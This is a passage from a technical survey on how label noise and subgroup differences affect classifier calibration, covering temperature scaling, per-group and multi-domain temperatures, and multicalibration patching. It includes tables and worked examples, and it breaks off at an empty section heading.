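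Flawed labels can also make a model look better than it is. In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) scored one model's outlines of neck vertebrae and discs in 76 scans. The average Dice score was 0.897 against expert labels but 0.973 against labels from a second model, which had learned from many of the same expert labels and shared some of the first model's mistakes.

The machine labels also changed the result of the fairness audit. With the expert labels, none of 63 tests showed a significant difference between groups, but with the machine labels 11 did, all of them between age groups. The age gap shrank from 2.7 to 0.6 points, but the scores varied so much less within each group that the smaller gap became significant. Juni and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the size of a gap and the origin of the labels, as well as whether the gap is significant.

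Mistakes shared by the classifier and the labels would be more harmful in a calibration audit. They raise measured accuracy, so a classifier that is overconfident on a minority subgroup can appear underconfident there.

Wang and colleagues construct an example in which label noise hides a difference between two groups. A quarter of one group's labels are wrong, and the classifier appears to detect half of the positive cases in both groups. Measured against the true labels, it detects two thirds in the group with noisy labels and half in the other.

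### Measured effects on group calibration

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, measured how label errors change ECE within groups. Four of their six two-class tasks used Californian census records to predict employment, public health insurance, income above $25,000, and income above $50,000. The other two were to predict loan defaults at a bank and toxicity in online comments. They used logistic regression, boosted trees and an 18-layer network, and compared the largest group by race or sex with the smallest.

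In one experiment, researchers kept each model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. In another, they flipped training labels, retrained the model and tested it on the original labels. In both, ECE changed by a larger percentage in the smallest group than in the largest on every dataset, on average 1.5 times as much. On an income task, flipping 10% of the test labels changed ECE by at least 20%. In the smallest groups, flipping even 5% of the training labels changed ECE considerably. The neural network was less sensitive to wrong training labels than the simpler models.

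These flips affected all groups at the same rate, so the experiments don't test noise confined to a minority. Group size alone can't explain the results for test labels, because with two classes and accuracy $a$, flipping a share $e$ of the labels lowers measured accuracy by $e(2a-1)$ on average, however large the group is. The groups may have differed in accuracy or in their initial ECE, which determines the percentage change. Size matters more in training, where a small group may have too few correctly labeled examples left for the model to learn from.

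Adebayo and colleagues then tested whether training methods designed for noisy labels protect both groups. They turned CIFAR-10 into a two-class task and inverted 35% of the pictures in one class and 65% in the other. By their count, the minority group made up 30% of the data. They trained 18-layer networks with three methods. One estimates a noise matrix that depends on the input, one treats suspect examples as unlabelled, and one uses a loss function that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The majority group's calibration stayed reliable while fewer than about 25% of the labels were wrong, but the minority group's was sensitive even to low levels of noise.

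Their remedy is to find and change the training labels that do the most harm to a group's calibration. For a training example $z$ with label $y$, they estimate the effect of changing the label without retraining the model:

$$-\nabla_\theta\,\text{ECE}(S)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_y \nabla_\theta\, \ell(z)$$

$S$ is a set of test examples from the group, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\ell$ is the training loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to $\theta$. The last factor is the change in a training example's loss gradient when its label changes. Multiplying by $-H^{-1}$ converts this into a change in the weights, and the first factor converts that into a change in the group's ECE.

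In a test with logistic regression and 20% wrong training labels, they ranked the training examples by this estimate, flipped the labels of the top 20% and trained for one more pass over the data. Calibration improved in every group, most in the smallest. Ranking by training loss was much worse at finding wrong labels, perhaps because a model can memorise them, which makes their loss low.

The remedy needs correct labels in $S$, since otherwise it would change training labels to agree with the noise. Adebayo and colleagues tested it only on logistic regression because the calculation is difficult for deep networks. They also present a proof that relabelling can't increase a group's ECE, but they only show that an upper bound on the ECE doesn't increase, so the ECE itself could still rise within that bound.

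### When the network can recognise the subgroup

The effect of label noise in one subgroup depends on whether the inputs reveal who belongs to it. Suppose every input clearly belongs to one of two classes, and 30% of the labels are wrong in a minority that makes up 20% of the training data. A network that can recognise the minority and learns how often each label occurs gives the true class a probability of 0.70 in the minority and 1 elsewhere, which makes it 30 percentage points underconfident on the minority. If it can't recognise the minority, it gives the true class a probability of 0.94 for every input and is only 6 points underconfident on the minority.

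Stanley and colleagues studied label noise concentrated in one subgroup using about 192,000 mammograms. An 18-layer network classified breast tissue as dense (categories C and D) or not dense (A and B). They grouped the images either by the maker of the imaging machine, which a network could recognise perfectly, or into random thirds, which it couldn't recognise at all. They then changed the label from "dense" to "not dense" for 30% of the category C patients in one subgroup at a time.

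They then chose the score above which the network predicts "dense" so that 10% of the non-dense validation images exceeded it. The table gives the share of dense test images that the network detected in the affected subgroup, measured with the original labels:

| Subgroup with noisy labels | Share of images | No noise | Noisy training labels | Noisy training and validation labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
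| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

For the two recognisable minorities, most of the damage came from the training labels. The network learned to give their dense images lower scores, while the majority largely determined the threshold. Correct validation labels therefore couldn't repair the damage. For Hologic, the validation labels mattered far more. Correct detections counted as false alarms when their labels were wrong, so keeping false alarms at 10% required a much higher threshold.

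The study measured detection and false alarm rates, not calibration. The lower scores suggest that the network's probabilities of "dense" were too low for Fujifilm and GE, but the results don't show by how much. The experiment also covered only one noise level and one direction of error.

### How noise strengthens spurious features

Label noise in a minority subgroup can also make a network rely more on a misleading cue. If someone labels a landbird over water as a waterbird, the label matches the background, and the training set has one fewer counterexample to that cue.

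In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) analyse a linear classifier with enough weights to fit any set of labels. Training then tends towards the smallest weights that fit the data. The classifier can rely on genuine features or on a spurious one, and must memorise every example that the features it relies on get wrong.

With $n$ training examples, let $\gamma$ be the share in which the spurious feature matches the true class, and let $\eta$ be the rate of uniform label noise. A classifier that uses the genuine features memorises the $n\eta$ examples with wrong labels. One that uses the spurious feature memorises the correctly labelled minority and the wrongly labelled majority, or $n[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta]$ examples. The difference is $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$. This is the quantity in their theorem, which states that with high probability the spurious classifier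 has the smaller weights if

$$\|w_{\text{inv}}\|^2 - \|w_{\text{spu}}\|^2 \ge n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)\,C.$$

The left side is the extra weight that the genuine features need because they are harder to learn, and $C$ is the average weight needed to memorise an example. In the simulations, $n$ was 1,000 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so without noise the spurious classifier had to memorise 10 more examples than the genuine one, but at 25% noise it had to memorise only 5 more. The error on the minority was almost zero with clean labels and rose steadily with noise. Adding data brought the error back down, as expected from the factor $n$.

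Both classifiers must memorise the wrong labels in the majority, so those labels don't affect the difference between their counts. Noise confined to the minority therefore gives the same difference as noise everywhere. The theorem covers only uniform noise up to 50%, but the count can be extended. When more than half of the minority's labels are wrong, the spurious feature fits the recorded labels better than the genuine features do.

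Label noise concentrated in one subgroup can also make wrong predictions more confident. In the earlier example with two cues, the background indicated the correct class in 95% of training pictures. The classifier was wrong on all of the remaining 5%, where the cues conflicted, with a mean confidence of 0.858. If 60% of those conflicting pictures have flipped labels, the best classifier for the recorded labels is still wrong on all of them, and its mean confidence there rises to 0.943.

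Qiao and Low measured worst-group accuracy, but not calibration, on real images. Under standard training, 10% uniform noise reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4% on Waterbirds and from 88.1% to 63.1% on CelebA. Methods that resisted noise in simple tests with coloured digits had no consistent advantage on these datasets. Qiao and Low suggest that spurious features may not be much easier to learn than genuine ones in real data, and that pretraining limits memorisation by shortening training.

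### Training with noisy minority labels

Many methods for spurious correlations give extra weight to high-loss training examples, assuming they come from the minority group. *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out that wrong labels also cause high losses. If the true label conflicts with the background in 5% of pictures and 10% of all labels are wrong, about two thirds of the pictures whose given label conflicts with the background are mislabelled majority pictures. One such method, which retrains with extra copies of misclassified examples, had a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 84.6% without label noise, 56.5% at 10% noise and 6.0% at 20%.

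Oh and colleagues instead repeat the examples on which a first network is most uncertain. This kept worst-group accuracy above 81% with up to 30% label noise. The method requires reliable confidence from the first network, which must neither memorise wrong labels nor become overconfident.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, tested noise confined to minority groups. Their method, POTER, needs a small reference set of minority pictures with correct labels. Within each recorded class, it matches training pictures to reference pictures so that the average squared distance between their features, taken from a pretrained network, is as small as possible. Each training picture $i$ gets a number $f_i$ that measures how much this minimum distance would rise if the picture counted for more. Its weight in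 training is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are.

When a landbird on land is labeled "waterbird", POTER compares it with real waterbirds on land. Its features are far from theirs, so it gets little weight. POTER can therefore ignore many wrong labels without first training a network on them.

Jo and colleagues compared POTER with KNN-RAD, which corrects each label according to the most similar pictures and then retrains the last layer. The noise rate is the share of wrong labels within the affected groups, and the figures are worst-group accuracy in percent:

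| Noise in minority groups | Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, KNN-RAD | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 90.6 |
| 20% | 77.5 | 89.0 | 76.9 | 88.0 |
| 30% | 72.6 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 87.6 |
| 40% | 52.9 | 84.8 | 70.4 | 87.2 |
| 50% | 17.9 | 82.4 | 73.0 | 87.2 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 78.3 | 63.7 | 84.8 |

A few wrong labels can cause this damage. The two minority groups in Waterbirds have 240 training pictures, so 30% noise in those groups produces 72 wrong labels, or 1.5% of the training set. That noise reduced KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy from 91.0% to 72.6%. Uniform noise of 30%, which produces about 20 times as many wrong labels, reduced it only slightly more, to 68.9%. KNN-RAD also collapsed on Waterbirds once half of the minority labels were wrong, at which point a picture's neighbours no longer reliably indicate its label.

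POTER is designed to improve accuracy, and Jo and colleagues did not measure calibration. Accuracy still limits how well calibrated a model can be. A two-class model has at least 50% confidence in each prediction, so if it is right on only 7.5% of a group, it must be overconfident there by at least 42.5 points. POTER's accuracy is well above that level. But it gives minority pictures much more weight than their share of the data, so its probabilities may be poorly calibrated for a population in which the minority is rare.

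POTER also depends on its reference set. With clean training labels, flipping 30% of the reference labels lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 90.9% to 82.5%. Shrinking the reference set from 599 pictures to about 60, all correctly labeled, lowered it only to 89.8%. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), which takes a related approach, similarly recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the small set with group labels, not on the rest of the training data.

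## What one temperature can and cannot correct

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number $T$, which lowers the confidence of every prediction if $T$ is above 1 and raises it if $T$ is below 1. One temperature therefore can't correct both overconfidence in one subgroup and underconfidence in another.

### How to fit the temperature

A developer freezes the trained network's weights and runs it once on the calibration set. This gives the logits $z_{i1}, \dots, z_{iK}$ and the recorded label $y_i$ for each of $n$ examples. The developer then finds the positive $T$ with the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL):

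$$\hat T = \arg\min_{T>0}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\,\text{softmax}(z_i/T)_{y_i}$$

For every new input, the probabilities are then $\text{softmax}(z/\hat T)$.

The problem is easier to analyse in terms of $\beta = 1/T$, as Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show. The loss of one example is

$$\log\sum_{k} e^{\beta z_{ik}} - \beta z_{i,y_i}.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $\beta$ is $\sum_k p_{ik}(\beta)\,z_{ik}$, where $p_{ik}(\beta)$ is the scaled probability of class $k$. This is the logit we would expect if we drew the class at random from the scaled probabilities. The derivative of the second term is the logit of the recorded label. At the minimum, the two must be equal on average:

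$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_{ik}(\beta)\,z_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{i,y_i}.$$

The second derivative of the loss is the average variance of the logits under the scaled probabilities. It is never negative, so the loss is convex and a simple search finds the minimum. Guo and colleagues needed about ten iterations, which took a fraction of a second.

With two classes, the condition has a more familiar form. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the larger and the smaller logit, $q_i$ the scaled confidence, and $c_i$ equal to 1 if the prediction matches the recorded label and 0 otherwise. Then

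$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\,(q_i - c_i) = 0.$$

This means the calibration gap is zero when each example is weighted in proportion to its raw logit difference. Mattei and Loureiro describe an alternative by Clarté and colleagues that weights all examples equally and chooses $T$ so that average confidence equals accuracy.

Both versions give one equation for the whole calibration set, so if the set contains several subgroups, their errors only have to cancel overall. The equation also uses the recorded labels, whether or not they are correct. A wrong label usually has a lower logit than the true one, so label noise lowers the average on the right-hand side and raises the temperature, as it did in Penso's experiments.

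The search fails in two cases. If the network makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which would raise every confidence to 1. Mattei and Loureiro warn that this can happen simply because the set is too small, and suggest not letting $T$ fall below 1. The search also fails if the recorded labels have lower logits on average than the classes as a whole. The loss is then lowest at $\beta = 0$ (infinite temperature), where all classes are equally likely, so no finite positive temperature is best. This happens, for example, in a two-class subgroup with constant confidence and accuracy below one half.

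### Predictions stay the same

A positive temperature does not change the order of the logits, so a single network predicts the same class at every temperature. With two classes, the ranking of predictions by confidence also stays the same, so a wrong prediction that was more confident than a right one is still more confident after scaling.

Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear transformation of the logits that never changes a prediction. Matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant to each, can change predictions. When Guo and colleagues applied it to their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, test error rose from 27.8% to 38.8%.

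### A worked example

Take the earlier two-class classifier that is right 92% of the time on the majority and 72% on a minority that makes up 10% of the data. Suppose its raw confidence is 0.97 on every example. The logit difference is then $\ln(0.97/0.03) = 3.48$, and the temperature that lowers confidence to $q$ is

$$T = \frac{3.48}{\ln\bigl(q/(1-q)\bigr)}.$$

Since $d_i$ is the same for every example, the fitted temperature makes confidence equal to the accuracy on the calibration set. That accuracy is 0.90, which gives $T = 3.48/2.20 = 1.58$. Other calibration sets give other temperatures:

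| Calibration set | Temperature | Confidence | Gap in the majority | Gap in the minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 0.97 | +5 points | +25 points |
| Majority only | 1.42 | 0.92 | 0 | +20 points |
| 90% majority, 10% minority | 1.58 | 0.90 | −2 points | +18 points |
| Half and half | 2.29 | 0.82 | −10 points | +10 points |
| Minority only | 3.68 | 0.72 | −20 points | 0 |

The temperature of 1.58 reduces the error in both groups, because both were overconfident. But it leaves most of the minority's error in place.

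The overall loss does little to show that the minority is still 18 points overconfident after scaling with the pooled temperature. On the original mix, the pooled temperature lowers the NLL from 0.378 to 0.325, and a separate temperature for each group would lower it only to 0.310. One temperature thus achieves almost four fifths of the possible reduction.

### Clean and corrupted pictures

Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician Cox, who in 1958 used the same adjustment to test whether yes-or-no forecasts were calibrated. Guo and colleagues made it popular in 2017 by comparing it with more flexible methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset. It reduced the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 161-layer network on ImageNet from 6.3% to 2.0%. It worked less well on a collection of news articles, where ECE fell from 8.0%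 to 4.1%.

Matrix scaling raised ECE on CIFAR-100 to 25.5%. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had only 5,000 images to fit them. They assumed that the training, calibration and test data came from the same distribution, and they measured ECE on whole test sets. Their results therefore don't show whether one temperature works in each subgroup or after a distribution shift.

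In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) fitted temperatures on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths, so the fitting and test data no longer shared a distribution. ECE was low under mild corruption but rose considerably as the corruption got stronger. Temperature scaling was still much better than no scaling. This corruption affects every image, so it isn't subpopulation shift.

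### Refitting the temperature after a shift

Temperature scaling can fail on shifted data because the fitted temperature is wrong for that data, or because no single temperature would work there. One can distinguish these cases by fitting another temperature on the shifted data and checking whether it corrects the miscalibration.

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction Fidelity and Confidence Reliability in Overlapped Radiation-Detector Pulse Analysis*, made this comparison with a network that decides whether a detector signal contains one pulse or two overlapping ones. On unshifted signals it was 99.1% accurate and the best temperature was 0.973, so scaling hardly changed its confidence. They then added random noise, a constant offset or both to the signals, which reduced average accuracy to 60.7%:

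| Temperature fitted on | ECE on shifted signals | NLL on shifted signals |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 0.3696 | 4.54 |
| Unshifted signals | 0.3702 | 4.67 |
| Shifted signals | 0.1142 | 0.64 |

The wrong temperature clearly caused most of the problem. But ECE was still 0.101 under the same combination of noise and offset that Hong and colleagues used to fit the temperature, so one temperature did not fully correct even that condition. The new NLL is only slightly better than 0.69, the score of a classifier that always gives both classes a probability of one half. Scaling lowered the network's confidence but could not restore its accuracy. Like the corrupted pictures, these signals test a change that affects all inputs.

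A mathematical model can sometimes predict the new temperature. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as users in a social network, partly from the features of their neighbours. In his simplified model there are two equally common classes, and the logit difference $t$ between them follows a normal distribution within each class. If the means are $m$ and $-m$ and the variance is $s^2$, a prediction with logit difference of size $t$ has

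$$\text{confidence} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa t}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{2m}{s^2}.$$

If $\kappa$ is below 1, the network is overconfident, and a temperature of $1/\kappa$ corrects the overconfidence exactly. $\kappa$ is the same ratio of class distance to variance that determined calibration in Wald and colleagues' linear classifier.

Bahi then derives $\kappa$ from the graph. Let $h$ be the share of links that join nodes of the same class, with $h_s$ for the original graph and $h_t$ for the new one. Let $\rho$ be the squared strength of the class signal in the features divided by the variance of the noise. For a network that is calibrated on the original graph and averages the features of many neighbours,

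$$\kappa = \frac{(2h_t-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\bigr)}{(2h_s-1)\,\bigl(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With $\rho = 1$, a fall in $h$ from 0.8 to 0.6 gives $\kappa = 0.28$ and a temperature of 3.6, because neighbours then predict a node's class less reliably. A rise in $h$ from 0.8 to 0.9 makes the network underconfident and gives a temperature of 0.62. In simulations, the predicted temperatures differed from the best ones by 0.11 on average.

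Bahi also added noise to the node features of five real graphs and compared temperatures fitted before and after the shift. The table gives ECE on the shifted data:

| Graph | No scaling | Fitted before the shift | Fitted after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.020 |
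| questions | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

One temperature was enough on every graph when it was fitted with labels from the shifted data. To avoid needing those labels, Bahi estimated accuracy on the shifted data from the network's confidence and the stability of its predictions under small changes to the input. This was worse than keeping the old temperature on four of the five graphs. On amazon-ratings, the estimated accuracy was 81% but the actual accuracy was 38%, and ECE rose to 0.432.

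Without labels, no method can entirely remove the risk of miscalibration. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two populations whose inputs look identical. In one, 25% of the answers are correct, and in the other, 75% are. A method without labels must assign the same probability in both, so it is wrong by at least 25 points in at least one of them.

These graph shifts do not change the proportions of subgroups either. The thyroid study by Sherif and colleagues is closer, since cancer was more common among its test patients. The old temperature again left a higher ECE on those patients.

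### A temperature fitted at another accuracy level

Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, tested a more extreme change in proportions. Their system answers questions by finding passages in Wikipedia and choosing a short span of text as the answer. They resampled its predictions so that 90% were correct in one set and 10% in the other, then fitted a temperature on one set and applied it to the other:

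| Accuracy where fitted | Temperature | Accuracy where tested | ECE without scaling | ECE with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 10% | 70.0% | 80.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 90% | 8.0% | 63.9% |

Scaling did worse than no scaling in both directions. Si and colleagues chose temperatures by ECE instead of NLL because a question's candidates can include several correct answers or none. The temperature of exactly 10 may also be the upper limit of their search.

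They call this a subpopulation shift, and it fits the definition, with correct and incorrect predictions as the two subgroups. But accuracy is 100% in one group and 0% in the other, so they differ far more than real subgroups usually do. In the worked example, moving from an all-majority to an all-minority population changes accuracy by only 20 points. The experiment therefore shows how the failure happens, but not how large it is likely to be in practice.

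Si and colleagues also fitted a temperature on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and applied it to three other sets of questions:

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE without scaling | ECE with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 32.9% | 27.1% | 4.0% |
| TriviaQA | 33.6% | 25.4% | 6.4% |
| HotpotQA | 24.9% | 41.0% | 12.5% |
| SQuAD | 12.4% | 41.7% | 12.4% |

The temperature helped on all four question sets. It transferred best to TriviaQA, where accuracy was almost the same as on Natural Questions, and left about twice as much error on the two sets with lower accuracy. Three transfers are too few to establish a rule, and the sets contain different questions rather than new mixes of the same subgroups.

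After temperature scaling, ECE can be low even when the confidence scores give little information about whether individual answers are correct. On HotpotQA, scaling moved every confidence score to between 0.1 and 0.5. In a separate comparison on Natural Questions, temperature scaling had an ECE of 4.7%, while giving every answer the same confidence, equal to the accuracy on the development data, had an ECE of 2.0%.

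### When one temperature is enough

To share a temperature, subgroups need logits that are too large by the same factor, but they don't need equal accuracy. Suppose the classifier in the worked example had a raw confidence of 0.79 on the minority and 0.97 on the majority. A temperature of 1.42 would lower these to the correct values, 0.72 and 0.92. The classifier would then be calibrated in both groups, and therefore in any mix of them. Bahi proves a similar result for graphs. If $\kappa$ is the same for every node, a separate temperature for each node can't improve on a single one.

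Some evidence suggests that calibration errors are often uniform. When Guo and colleagues tried vector scaling, which fits a separate factor for each class, the factors were nearly equal. But classes in a balanced image dataset differ from minority groups with misleading backgrounds. A network that relies on the background can be equally confident on waterbirds and landbirds pictured over land, but much less accurate on the waterbirds.

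Calibration error can also vary within an ordinary test set. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*, found that a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 was very overconfident on a small share of the images and much less so on the rest. Their method, one of several that use more than one temperature, therefore predicts a different temperature for each image.

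When a model is badly overconfident on every task, even a temperature fitted on another task can help. Afrin and Shihab asked eight language models to state the probability that another model's answer was correct, on eight tasks that included mathematics, summarising and programming. They fitted a temperature on one task and applied it to another, for all 448 combinations of model and task pair. Average ECE fell from 0.393 to 0.281, and the Brier score got worse in only 13% of cases. Fitting the temperature on 16 labelled answers from the new task gave an ECE of 0.254 and worsened the Brier score in 9% of cases, though the difference between 13% and 9% is well within the margin of error.

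The remaining ECE overstates the miscalibration because each test had only 24 answers in four bins, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have shown an ECE of around 0.15. As with the question-answering sets, the shift is a change of task, not of subgroup proportions.

The old temperature also works only if predictions with a given raw confidence are right as often as before. A large change in overall accuracy suggests that they aren't, but the temperature can fail even when accuracy stays the same. Afrin and Shihab give an example in which a model rates half of the answers 25% likely to be correct and the other half 75%. These ratings could be accurate on one task and reversed on the next, where answers rated 25% are right 75% of the time and vice versa. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but the calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5, which only labels from the new task can reveal.

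## Calibrators that use group labels or several domains

When a model is overconfident to different degrees on different subgroups, a single temperature can't fit all of them well. Developers who know, for example, which subgroup or hospital each calibration example came from can partly avoid this problem.

### A temperature for each group

The simplest method fits a separate temperature on each group's calibration examples. Brahmbhatt, Rathore and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fair and Calibrated Models*, call the two-group version dual temperature scaling. For each new input, the user looks up the group and applies its temperature. The predicted classes stay the same, as with a single temperature.

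In the earlier worked example, temperatures of 1.42 for the majority and 3.68 for the minority remove the calibration gap in both groups, so the classifier stays calibrated in any mix of the two. The calibration set doesn't need a realistic mix, so a developer can collect extra minority examples without distorting the majority's temperature.

Each group does need enough labels of its own. If every example in a group has the same raw confidence, its scaled confidence equals the group's measured accuracy. With $n$ labels and a true accuracy of $a$, the average squared error of that estimate is $a(1-a)/n$. If a pooled temperature leaves the group's confidence wrong by $\delta$, a separate one is better on average once

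$$n > \frac{a(1-a)}{\delta^2}.$$

This ignores the pooled temperature's sampling error, which is small in a large calibration set. For a minority with an accuracy of 0.72, an 18-point error justifies a separate temperature after 7 examples, a 5-point error after about 80, and a 2-point error after about 500. But 7 examples are too few in practice, because there is a 10% chance that the classifier gets them all right, and the fitted temperature then falls to zero. If the minority makes up 1% of the population, a random sample needs about 50,000 people to include 500 from the minority.

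Wrong labels concentrated in the group are a further risk, since a separate temperature absorbs their whole effect.

### When group membership is unknown

Suppose software guesses the group from the input and is right 90% of the time in both groups, and its mistakes are unrelated to whether the class prediction is correct. Because the majority is nine times as large, half of the inputs flagged as minority actually come from the majority. The developer can fit the temperatures on the true groups in the calibration set or on the guessed ones. In use, only the guess is available:

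| Temperatures | Gap in the majority | Gap in the minority | Gap among inputs flagged as minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | −2 points | +18 points | +8 points |
| Fitted on true groups | −2 points | +2 points | −10 points |
| Fitted on guessed groups | −1 point | +11 points | 0 |

Fitting on the true groups improves calibration for the minority much more, and the 2-point gaps between confidence and accuracy don't depend on the group mix. However, it makes the model underconfident on the flagged inputs. Fitting on the guessed groups calibrates the model on the flagged inputs only for the original mix. If the minority grows to half of the population, the model becomes 8 points overconfident on those inputs.

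Some subgroups can't be looked up because they depend on the label, which the network has to predict. In Waterbirds, for example, each subgroup combines a background with a label. Grouping by background alone wouldn't help the earlier classifier with two cues, since the temperature fitted for each background would be 1.

### Multi-domain temperature scaling

A developer may have labelled data from several hospitals and want reliable confidence at a new one. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, designed a method for this situation. They fit an ordinary temperature $\hat T_k$ on each of $K$ calibration domains. They then take the features $\Psi(x)$ that the network passes to its last layer, and fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature of the domain each example came from:

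$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\bigl(\langle\Psi(x_{i,k}),\theta\rangle - \hat T_k\bigr)^2.$$

A new input gets the temperature $\langle\Psi(x),\hat\theta\rangle$, so the user doesn't need to know its domain. The network itself doesn't change.

Yu and colleagues demonstrated the problem on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet pictures at five strengths, making 76 domains with the clean pictures included. They fitted one temperature for a 50-layer network on all the domains together. Calibration was much worse on individual domains, such as the pictures with the strongest Gaussian noise, than on the pooled data. Moving from the pool to one domain is a subpopulation shift because the pool contains every corruption and only the proportions change.

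For the main test on ImageNet-C, they calibrated on the clean pictures and the weakest and strongest corruptions, then tested on the three strengths in between. They also used RxRx1, a set of microscope pictures of cells in which each domain is one experiment, with 4 calibration domains and 14 new ones. GLDv2 consists of photographs of landmarks from different clients, with 30 calibration domains and 14 new ones. The table gives the ECE of 50-layer networks in percent, averaged over domains:

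| Data | Calibration domains, one temperature | Calibration domains, multi-domain | New domains, no scaling | New domains, one temperature | New domains, multi-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 5.8 | 3.8 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| RxRx1 | 9.8 | 2.9 | 26.2 | 13.8 | 5.3 |
| GLDv2 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 11.4 | 10.8 | 9.8 |

The method had the lowest average ECE with every network tested, but the benefit varied widely. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-C, it reduced ECE on new domains only from 4.0% to 3.9%. On each dataset, it improved calibration on more than half of the new domains and did slightly worse than a single temperature on the rest. It helped most where the single temperature had failed badly. More elaborate regressions hardly changed the results.

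Small domains inflate ECE, so the absolute calibration gap is a useful check. The average gap on new domains fell from 13.7 to 4.8 points for RxRx1 but only from 9.4 to 8.1 for GLDv2, so most of the remaining error on GLDv2 is real miscalibration rather than inflation from small domains.

The main objection is that the calibration domains must resemble the new ones. The ImageNet-C test was favourable because the corruption strength of every new domain lay between those of two calibration domains. Yu and colleagues' theorem states that the error on a new domain is at most the sum of four terms: a weighted average of the errors on the calibration domains, half the distance between the new inputs and the closest mixture of calibration inputs, the error of the best single calibrator for both the calibration and new domains, and a sampling term. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the distance,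 but the third term depends on labels from the new domain and can be large even if the new inputs resemble the calibration inputs.

The method also needs the domain to be identifiable from a single input. Blur meets this condition, but a weaker link between background and label does not, because it only shows up across many pictures. Suppose the two-cue classifier has two calibration domains of equal size, in which the background is right 95% and 70% of the time. The best temperatures are 1 and about 2.6, respectively. Both domains contain the same kinds of picture in different proportions, so the regression predicts the same compromise for both domains, a temperature of about 1.7 when the cues agree and 2.0 when they disagree.

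A batch of inputs gives more information than a single input, since the cues agree in 77% of pictures in one domain and 62% in the other. *Domain-adaptive and Subgroup-specific Cascaded Temperature Regression for Out-of-distribution Calibration* (2024) uses this kind of information to predict temperatures. It takes the means and covariances of features, first for each predicted class and then for each level of confidence. Every new input can be grouped in both ways without a group label.

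### How multicalibration algorithms patch predictions

When groups overlap, fitting a temperature for every combination of them would leave few examples in each. Multicalibration algorithms instead correct one group at a time. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) introduced the original algorithm. For a two-class task, it sorts the predicted probabilities into bins and looks for a group and a bin in which the average prediction differs from the average outcome by more than a set tolerance. It shifts the predictions for that group and bin by the difference, then repeats the process until no difference exceeds the tolerance.

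If a cell holds a share $\mu$ of the data and its average error is $r$, the patch lowers the mean squared error by $\mu r^2$. The squared error can't fall below zero, so the loop must end if it skips very small cells.

Take the earlier example of four equally large groups whose errors cancel within each sex and each age group. Suppose the predicted probability is 0.6 throughout, while the true rate is 0.5 for young women and older men, and 0.7 for young men and older women. If a developer adds "young women" to a list that has only women, men, the young and the old, the algorithm makes these patches:

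1. It lowers young women to 0.5.
2. The only women still at 0.6 are older, so it raises them to 0.7.
3. The only young people still at 0.6 are men, so it raises them to 0.7.
4. The only people left at 0.6 are older men, so it lowers them to 0.5.

One extra group was enough to correct all four. To make predictions for new people, the software must store the patches and replay them in order, as *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes, so it needs to know which groups each person belongs to. A patch can also change the predicted class by moving a probability across 0.5, which a positive temperature never does.

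### When patching helps

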